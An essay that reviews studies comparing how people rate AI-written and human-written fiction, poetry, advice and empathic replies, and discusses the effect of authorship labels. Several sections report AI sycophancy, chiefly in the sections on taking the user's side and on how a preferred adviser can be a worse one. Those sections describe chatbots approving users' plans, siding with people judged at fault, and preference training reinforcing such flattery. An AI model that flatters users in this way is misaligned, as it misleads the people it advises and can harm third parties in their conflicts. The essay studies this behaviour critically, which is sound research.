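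Another 905 people read two stories on the same theme and tried to pick the one written by a human. They succeeded about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. Familiarity with fiction did not help, but experience with AI did. This fits Davis's view that the signs of AI writing are easy to learn from examples. It also suggests that reading widely and recognising the patterns in a model's writing are different skills, so a keen reader of novels may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a story has the same structure as thousands of others.

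A less formal test had a similar result. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories, some by established fantasy authors and some by AI, and asked the public to judge them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test* reports that 964 people voted. An AI story came first, and the AI stories scored higher on average. The voters identified the origin of three stories correctly, got three wrong and could not decide on two. Many were presumably fantasy fans, but they chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of fans.

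Lay readers don't prefer AI fiction in every experiment. In an article in Down To Earth, a group of university professors describe three experiments with more than 2,000 people, who generally found human stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation", the feeling of being carried into the world of the story. It differs from quality, since a reader might well admire a clear, competent story without being drawn into it. That difference may not explain the conflicting results, because the experiments also used different stories. Lay readers often prefer AI fiction, but their preference depends on the stories and probably on the question they are asked.

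### The same prose before both groups

Unlike the studies above, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares lay readers of prose with highly trained ones. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. They gave these writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same task, which was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The instructions included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

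The 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers then judged the passages, though no writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, judges also saw the original author's version and chose the passage closer to it in style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues later repeated the contest with a model that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the books of the author it was to imitate. The results for both rounds are below. An odds ratio above 1 favours AI.

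| AI passages | Readers | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI's share of choices | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | Lay | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | Lay | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human one. When there are only two options, the second number is the first turned upside down, so dividing by it squares the odds. If p is AI's share of the choices, then

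OR = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = (p/(1 − p))²

and therefore p = √OR/(1 + √OR). For trained readers judging the quality of prompted prose, √0.13 is about 0.36, and 0.36/1.36 is a little over a quarter. The formula reproduces the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned model, such as 70% for an odds ratio of 5.42. So an odds ratio of 0.13 does not mean that trained readers chose the human passage eight times as often. They chose it a little under three times as often.

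That is still a strong preference, but lay readers leaned the other way. Their 57% for prompted AI is close to the result of a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of the more than 86,000 readers who took it preferred the AI-written text.

Trained readers also agreed with each other far more than lay readers did. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among several judges, with 0 for the amount expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of the prompted passages, it was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for lay readers. Two lay readers shown the same pair would make the same choice about 55% of the time, and two trained readers about three-quarters of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among lay readers to their diverse tastes. Many lay readers may also have had no strong preference, and kappa cannot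 distinguish between these explanations. A small average preference for AI can be real even if most people would struggle to explain their choices.

High agreement among trained readers shows that they were responding to something they could all see in the text, but it doesn't prove that they are right, since people from similar programmes may have learned to dislike the same things.

### Clichés, and what they leave unexplained

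Trained readers noticed clichés, among other things. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones. Trained readers liked a passage less the higher it scored, and their odds of choosing it for its style were about 6 times lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Lay readers did not mark passages down for the same signs of AI writing.

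The researchers then tested how much of this effect particular prose features explained. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of it, a fairly small share, and three stylistic features together accounted for about 25%. These features don't explain the other three-quarters of what put trained readers off.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the short explanations that judges wrote for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. They sometimes said that it moved them, without saying how. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and about whether these served the meaning of the passage. Some of the difference may be vocabulary, because an MFA teaches people how to explain a preference as well as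 how to form one. But vocabulary alone seems unlikely to explain why the preference for AI writing was 57% among lay readers and 27% among trained readers.

Lay readers valued clarity in poems, stories and prose. In a message of advice or condolence, clarity may be most of what matters. But a fiction writer may leave something unsaid for the reader to work out, and a reader comparing two excerpts quickly has little reason to do that work. The lay readers in this experiment had to spend at least 30 seconds on each comparison, which is enough time to notice which passage flows better.

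### After training on an author's books

The trained readers changed their minds in the second round. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors from their list, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passages from these descriptions. They left the passages used in the contest out of the training and checked that the models had not copied sentences from the books.

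Trained readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for style. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new passages, and clichés no longer accounted for a measurable part of trained readers' choices. Lay readers, who already leaned towards AI, chose it even more often.

The result on style is less surprising given that the models had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts and whatever they already knew. The result on quality is more important but less certain. It rests on a single AI passage for each of the 30 authors, and the confidence interval for trained readers runs from about 52% to 63%. AI did better than the human writers in the great majority of the 30 cases, but those counts combine both groups of readers, and lay readers supplied seven of every eight judgements, so they are weak evidence of how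 consistent the trained readers were from one author to another.

The contest also tested an unusual kind of writing, since the human passages were imitations written to a detailed outline. The result therefore does not show that AI writes better than these writers do in their own voices, or as well as the authors both sides were imitating. It also does not extend to whole novels. Imitating a style for 450 words is probably close to the ideal task for a model that has just been trained on thousands of passages of about that length.

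Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that trained readers preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% of cases afterwards. These figures are a little more lopsided than those in the table, perhaps because they count the majority verdict on each pair. They don't independently confirm the table, since both appear to draw on the same 28 experts, 50 authors and two rounds. The paper adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that AI had written passages they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Several responded that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. That view may be sensible, but it means giving up the idea that trained readers can tell the difference from the text alone.

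### Which readers a model would learn from

Before fine-tuning, the choice of raters would have reversed the direction of training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, trained readers' choices put the prompted AI prose 1.02 points below the human prose, and lay readers' choices put it 0.30 points above. A reward model fitted to the first group would push a language model away from its stock style, and one fitted to the second would reinforce it. In a mixed pool, AI prose would win more than half of the choices unless trained readers supplied at least 24% of them. A company that hires raters without regard to literary education is unlikely to reach that proportion by accident. (Raters in training usually compare two AI outputs, so the exact figure would differ, but a clichéd output and a fresher one would raise the same problem.)

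The low agreement among lay readers makes this worse, because preference training can turn a slight preference in the group into something the model does almost every time. Many lay readers in the experiment chose the human passage, but a model trained on the group's combined choices would get little reward for writing the kind of passage those readers preferred.

Hiring trained raters would have helped with the prompted prose of 2024, but trained readers came to prefer the prose of fine-tuned models. These models used no one's ratings and learned only by imitating published books, at a median cost of $81 per author, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The signs trained readers relied on were largely habits of a particular generation of models, and a company can remove such habits without giving a text any more depth. Trained readers still favoured the fine-tuned prose by a smaller margin than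 lay readers did, but their judgement was no longer a dependable way to tell human writing from AI writing.

If we take the 27% as evidence that prompted AI prose was worse than the writers' imitations, we should also take the 58% as evidence that the fine-tuned prose was better, at least at this length and in someone else's style. Davis, like Porter and Machery, values poems for how much they reward study. Such comparisons cannot easily measure this, because readers discover it by rereading and these experiments recorded only first impressions.

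## Advice: being preferred and being good for the person advised

People usually read a poem for its own sake, but they ask for advice because they have something to decide. Researchers can therefore study what happens after people read the advice, but most comparisons of AI and human advisers measure only readers' first impressions.

### Columnists and an ethicist

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns, such as Dear Abby and Miss Manners, and had ChatGPT (using GPT-4) answer them. Each of 404 participants read one question with both answers, without knowing who had written which. They chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall, and as a group they preferred ChatGPT's on all five measures. Its answers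 were about twice as long as the columnists', so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 new people and answers of matching length. Participants again preferred ChatGPT's answers.

Howe and colleagues plot these shares without stating them, but their test statistics reveal the size of the lead. If a share p of the 400 usable responses in the second survey favoured ChatGPT, then

t = (p − 0.5)/√(p(1 − p)/399)

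For the question about which answer was better, t was 10.2, which gives about 73%. The same formula gives 69% for empathy and 77% for completeness. Yet 85% of these people said they would want a human to answer their own dilemma. The columnists may have been at a disadvantage, since they also write to entertain readers who don't share the problem.

Two other comparisons used The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In the 2025 paper *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues reported that Americans found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the two did not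 clearly differ. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to be skeptical of such results, because hard dilemmas have no clear right answer to check a crowd's opinion against.

GPT-4o may also have seen some of Appiah's published answers in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after their model, GPT-4, came out. They also showed the model one of Appiah's answers so it would write in a similar style. Their judges were 100 lay people, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

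Some judges scored single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and the difference between GPT-4 and Appiah was negligible (d = 0.08). Others saw both answers and picked the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time (59.6% among lay people, 55.5% among experts and 51.3% among MBA students). Only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their figure runs from about 34% to 75%, so it is unclear which adviser experts prefer.

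The lead over Appiah is much smaller than the lead over the columnists. Appiah may be a stronger opponent, but matching his style probably narrowed the lead too. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that result to style.

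Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 lay people about the same dilemmas. One group, before seeing any advice, preferred an AI adviser to a human expert in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers, knowing who wrote each, and chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read them without being told who wrote them and chose the AI's in 53.7%. Reading the advice may not fully explain the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%, because the question also changed. The first group said whom they wanted advice from, and the others said which advice was more useful.

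Professional training reverses people's preferences about advice less consistently than it did for prompted fiction. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) reports that licensed clinicians, judging blind, found GPT-4's psychological advice as good as or better than the experts' advice in a Swedish newspaper column. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit advice for both effectiveness and warmth. But *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes a study in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. The professionals agreed that ChatGPT was more empathetic. Their knowledge of sleep presumably changed how they judged the advice but not how they judged its tone.

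### From a rating to an outcome

Suppose Maryam, the bereaved woman in the earlier example, asks for advice on how to sleep better and on whether to tell her mother about the debts her brother left. If she follows the advice about sleep, a month later she can count the hours she sleeps. That count doesn't depend on whether she liked the adviser, and no rating of a poem provides this kind of evidence.

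One person's experience still proves little, because Maryam might have slept better by then anyway. An experiment needs a comparison group, ideally people randomly assigned to receive different advice or none. It also needs a result that everyone accepts as an improvement, which will be hard to find for her question about the debts.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both ratings and behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, 144 of them discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, 150 discussed it with another participant, and 129 had no adviser. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person.

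| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Agreement with and reassurance about the person's first idea (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |

These differences are large, but donations hardly varied. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. But the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The reported figures imply a standard error of about £2.90 for the gap between AI advice and no advice, so AI advice could have changed average donations by anything from a £10 drop to a £1 rise.

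The advice may have had so little effect because the AI mostly approved of the plans people already had. It approved of the person's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it almost never challenged anyone. When the researchers had the model make the decision on its own, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI was accommodating the person it was talking to.

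The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of charity, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The main results were the same among those who did. The experiment shows that people can rate one adviser far above another without acting differently. A bigger limitation is that it doesn't show which adviser was better for them, because there is no correct donation.

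### Taking the user's side

Advice about a quarrel is a harder test, because agreeing with the person who asks may hurt someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people who answered approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' approval rate was 47%.

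These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The human answers also came largely from Reddit, which Maier and colleagues consider unusually argumentative. Their experiment avoids this problem by comparing human and AI advisers in the same sort of chat, and the AI still approved far more often.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This widely quoted figure shows that the models were poor at recognising what the community saw as bad behaviour, but on its own it doesn't show that they favour the user. In the version of the paper that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first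 posted, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have sided with the writer half the time.

Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a supportive or a critical version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table gives the estimated effect of support compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

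| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

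Willingness to repair combined responses to three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. This combined measure fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

People therefore gave the higher rating to the reply that left them less willing to make peace. In the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged them to be at fault, this is a reasonable sign of bad advice. The real conflicts are less clear, because nobody knows who was to blame and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

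The comparison may also overstate the harm of support. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap probably comes from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral adviser, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes are not the same as willingness to apologise, but they suggest that a single supportive conversation does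 less harm than the table implies.

### Weeks later

People who say they intend to apologise may not do it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues followed 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for two to three weeks. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

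At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 62% of those who described their problem as very severe. But 59.5% of the hobby group also said this, so many of these actions were probably minor. Those who had discussed a problem felt worse for a while, and by the follow-up their wellbeing was no better than the hobby group's.

This is the most direct check on whether AI advice helps people, and it found no benefit beyond that of a casual chat. The test was limited, though, because one conversation about a career may take years to help, and a general measure of wellbeing could easily miss a small improvement in one part of life. The study also had no human adviser, so it doesn't rule out that AI advises as well as a friend or a professional.

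Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated advice in a study of 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, participants talked every other day to an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. Participants found the agreeable AI more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But the agreeable AI's users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral AI's users (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small and concerns feelings rather than events, but it favors the neutral AI, unlike the ratings.

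A long study does not necessarily measure whether advice worked. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Their research questions were about how participants dealt with the AI, such as how close they felt to it and whether they regretted what they had told it. The researchers would have had to ask about the participants' relationships to learn whether the advice was good.

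### How a preferred adviser can be a worse one

People in a quarrel already know their own side, so an adviser helps largely by pointing out what they have missed, which is often unwelcome. If people give higher ratings to advisers who agree with them, an adviser can improve its score by leaving out the most useful advice, and training on those ratings can strengthen the habit. Only the person who asked for advice rates it, so the other party to the quarrel has no say. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were less likely to mention the other party.

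Participants in these experiments described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests they didn't notice flattery that they might otherwise have corrected for. In Maier and colleagues' study, people who thought their adviser had agreed with them more were also less likely to feel manipulated, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, and that such friction can be good for a relationship.

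People can choose flattery without mistaking it for good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Experts may lean the same way. In *When AI Gives Advice*, they ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy.

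People may prefer AI advisers for their real merits. In the donation experiment, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It was also much more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. People would probably rate that above a few lines from a stranger, even without flattery. Among people who had talked to the AI, ratings of the advice correlated much more strongly with how rational they thought the adviser was (0.63) than with how much they thought it had agreed with them (0.25). This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, since people may call an adviser rational because they enjoyed its advice.

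A blind rating can reflect the patience and clarity of advice but not its availability, because researchers put both answers in front of the rater. Outside a study, a columnist answers only a few of the letters that arrive, and most people have no ethicist to consult. Maryam may have nobody else to ask at three in the morning. For many users, the fair comparison is between AI advice and no advice, and a preference for AI over Appiah has little bearing on that.

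In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, both given the same instructions about tone and style. People rated the sycophantic AI higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel validated (d = 0.73), but no better for information, meaning practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). In the three-week study, though, participants were asked how helpful the conversations were, and they rated the sycophantic AI higher. When people answer a general question about helpfulness or quality, they can count comfort as good advice. A high rating isn't grounds for distrusting an adviser, but the part that comes from agreement doesn't give people a reason to follow the advice.

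### Which advice can be checked

Whether an outcome can settle the matter depends on the question. The following are questions Maryam might ask.

| Question | What a researcher could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How can I sleep better? | Hours of sleep after a month | Her sleep may improve without advice |
| How much should I save? | Her savings and debts over many years | The result arrives too late to help her choose an adviser |
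| Should I apologise to my cousin? | Whether they are on good terms a year later | The cousin's view matters too, and the researcher may have no access to it |
| Should I change jobs? | Her income and satisfaction at work | Nobody can observe the job she did not take |
| Should I tell my mother about the debts? | Her mother's distress, or the trust between them | People disagree about which matters more |

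Advice about sleep, exercise or studying for an exam is the easiest to check, because the results arrive within weeks and most people agree on what counts as success. The results of financial advice can be measured too, but they take years to appear, so researchers simulate them. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and investing that standard economic models recommend. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, while around 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. The AI was worse at adjusting spending after a change in income and at rebalancing investments. Simulations can expose such errors without years of waiting, but they assume that people follow the advice and that the economic models are a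 good guide to what people need.

Advice about conflicts and careers is harder to check. Researchers can assign advisers at random and compare the groups a year later, though they can't say what would have happened to Maryam with a different adviser. Such a trial would show whether people who talked to an agreeable AI lost more friends, for example, but not whether they were better off without those friends.

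Outcomes can inform the answer to a moral question, such as the one about the debts, but they can't settle it, because people first have to agree on what a good outcome would be. Researchers can still test whether the advice is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) found that the chatbot gave contradictory answers to the same dilemma and that its answers still swayed people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that its advice on two famous dilemmas shifted from one version to the next towards whatever produces the best overall result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction more strongly than people do and showed a yes–no bias that people did not. Maier, who also worked on that study, warned that advice can seem compelling without being sound. Tests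 like these can expose an unreliable adviser, but they can't show whether consistent advice, such as telling everyone to hide family debts, is right.

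## What changes when readers know who wrote the text

Most of the readers in these experiments did not know who wrote the text they were judging. People who open a chatbot do know, and this tends to lower their opinion of what they read. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by researchers who disagree about the value of AI empathy, describes the rise in ratings from AI's wording and the drop from an AI label as "two dueling effects".

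Porter and Machery's poetry experiment measured the effects of both a poem's real author and what readers were told about its author. AI poems scored 0.67 standard deviations above human ones for overall quality. Whoever the real authors were, readers who were told that AI wrote all ten poems rated them 0.51 standard deviations lower than readers who were told that people wrote them. If the two effects simply add, a correctly labelled AI poem would still score 0.16 standard deviations above a correctly labelled human poem. A randomly chosen rating of the AI poem would then be higher than one of the human poem about 55% of the time, compared with 68% if both poems had the same label. This is only an estimate, because each reader was told the same thing about all ten poems, so nobody compared correctly labelled poems of both kinds.

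The label mattered less for relationship advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4, and varied the label independently of the real author. In their first experiment, the label's effect was too small to meet their statistical threshold. Nearly a third of that experiment's original participants could not recall who they had been told wrote the advice. The analysis left these people out, but since so many forgot the label, it probably made little impression on the rest. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. People rated the quality of AI-written advice 0.53 standard deviations higher than that of human-written advice, and an AI label lowered ratings by 0.26.

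### The same words under another name

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effect of the label alone. In its nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI, but some were told that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

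The authorship label mattered most when a reply stressed shared feeling and care. Similarly, in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, ratings of whether the writer seemed to share the friend's feelings depended on the label, and the wording had no measurable effect. The wording mainly affected ratings of how well the writer had detected those feelings.

Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without any prompting, that a reply labeled as human had been written with AI help, and they rated it lower. People also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2025) reports that they were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could answer at once. But waiting is easy in an experiment, and someone who can't sleep at three in the morning may choose differently.

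Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had already found both effects in people who received replies about their own difficulties from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, or from a human. AI and human replies did equally well when correctly labelled, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary. The AI label must therefore have lowered ratings about as much as the wording of the AI's replies had raised them.

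### Why AI's lead sometimes survives

In other experiments, readers still rated the AI-written text higher when they knew who had written what. The table shows AI's lead in points on five-point scales, for compassion in the Toronto experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues and for overall quality in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues.

| Human writers | Lead when readers did not know the author | Lead with correct labels | Share of the lead lost |
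|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lay writers (Toronto) | 0.65 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Crisis volunteers (Toronto) | 0.83 | 0.38 | 54% |
| Writers of relationship advice | 0.48 | 0.27 | 44% |

When replies were correctly labelled, Toronto raters also chose the AI's over the crisis volunteer's less often, in 62% of pairs rather than 74%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this cuts the gap between the scores a reward model would learn for the two kinds of reply by about half, from 1.05 to 0.49.

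These results are consistent with those of Rubin and colleagues, who gave everyone AI-written replies. They measured how much the AI label lowers a reply's ratings, while the Toronto experiments measured how much of AI's lead remains despite the label. The disagreement with Yin and colleagues is harder to explain. Their participants were the people in difficulty and rated how heard they felt, whereas the Toronto raters were strangers judging how compassionate a text was, with less reason to care whether anyone meant it. The Toronto raters also saw both replies side by side, which makes differences in wording easy to notice. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

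Telling readers who wrote a text can even reverse their preference. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 84 clinical psychology students rated three transcripts from human therapists and three from a version of ChatGPT. The students rated the AI's transcripts higher at first, but rated the therapists' higher once the researchers revealed the sources. However, these students were training for a profession that AI might replace, and the researchers deliberately swapped the labels between the two ratings. Some students may also have guessed what the study was about.

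### Asking for a person, then rating the AI higher

In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, people picked the human about 60% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. Three of the four studies asked them only to imagine the situations, so their choices may not have mattered much to them. The fourth asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose whether a person or the AI should reply to each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of them. They chose a person 58.4% of the time, about as often as in the other studies, and rated the AI's replies 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for feeling heard. Preferences varied between people, with about 48% choosing a person for most of their situations, 26% choosing the AI for most, and the rest splitting evenly.

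AI's lead depended on which human replies it was compared with. It was more than 0.8 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when Wenger and colleagues used the carefully selected replies from Toronto. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that the AI may also have gained from replying only to people who had asked for it.

Low expectations may explain another part of the pattern. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that people expect less empathy from AI than from humans, and that AI is more likely to exceed their expectations. A person might therefore ask for a human because they expect more empathy, then give the human a lower rating for falling short. If so, a high rating for a reply labelled as AI partly means "good for an AI", and is weak evidence that the person was wrong to choose a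 human.

### Care as a forecast

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University and one of Rubin's co-authors, thinks people have good reason to care who is speaking. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she argues that because empathy takes time and effort, a person who offers it to you shows that you matter to them. An AI gives up nothing to reply, so its reply can't show this, however good the words are.

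*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine empathy helps the recipient judge how close a relationship is and how much commitment to expect from it, but that empathy becomes less informative when it is easy to produce.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Maryam gets a long, attentive message from a stranger and wonders whether the stranger will stay in touch. Before reading it she would have put the chance at one half. Suppose people who mean to stay in touch write such a message 60% of the time, and people who don't write one 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

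(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose anyone can have an AI write the message in seconds, and people who don't mean to stay in touch send one 50% of the time. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The words are the same, but she can now learn almost nothing about the stranger from them. If this is roughly how people think, the participants who marked down a reply because they suspected AI help were reasoning sensibly.

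The evidence on effort is mixed. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. Wenger and colleagues also found that participants saw replies as more empathetic when they thought the replies had taken more effort, and in two of their studies the link was clearly stronger for human replies. But in all four of their studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been judging how much effort the text would have taken a person, or they may have forgotten that it took the AI none. Either way, people seem to value effort, but they judge it largely from the text, and the average human reply doesn't look as if it took much effort.

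The argument about the future also has a gap. An AI will be available every night, more reliably than most volunteers. If Maryam only wants someone to talk to, the AI's message is quite a good sign that she will have that, even though it took little effort to produce. But it doesn't indicate that she will get the kinds of help that take a friend, such as coming to the funeral or remembering her brother's birthday next year.

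### The experience machine

Some people would want the care to be real even if it made no difference to what happened later. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for taking such a wish seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would only make us feel as if we did. If he was right, we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

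Suppose Maryam believes a volunteer wrote message A, the long reply that an AI actually wrote. She feels that someone cares about her, but nobody does. A blind rating measures that feeling but can't measure whether someone actually cares. On Nozick's view, the lack of real care could reasonably matter to her even if she never found out about it.

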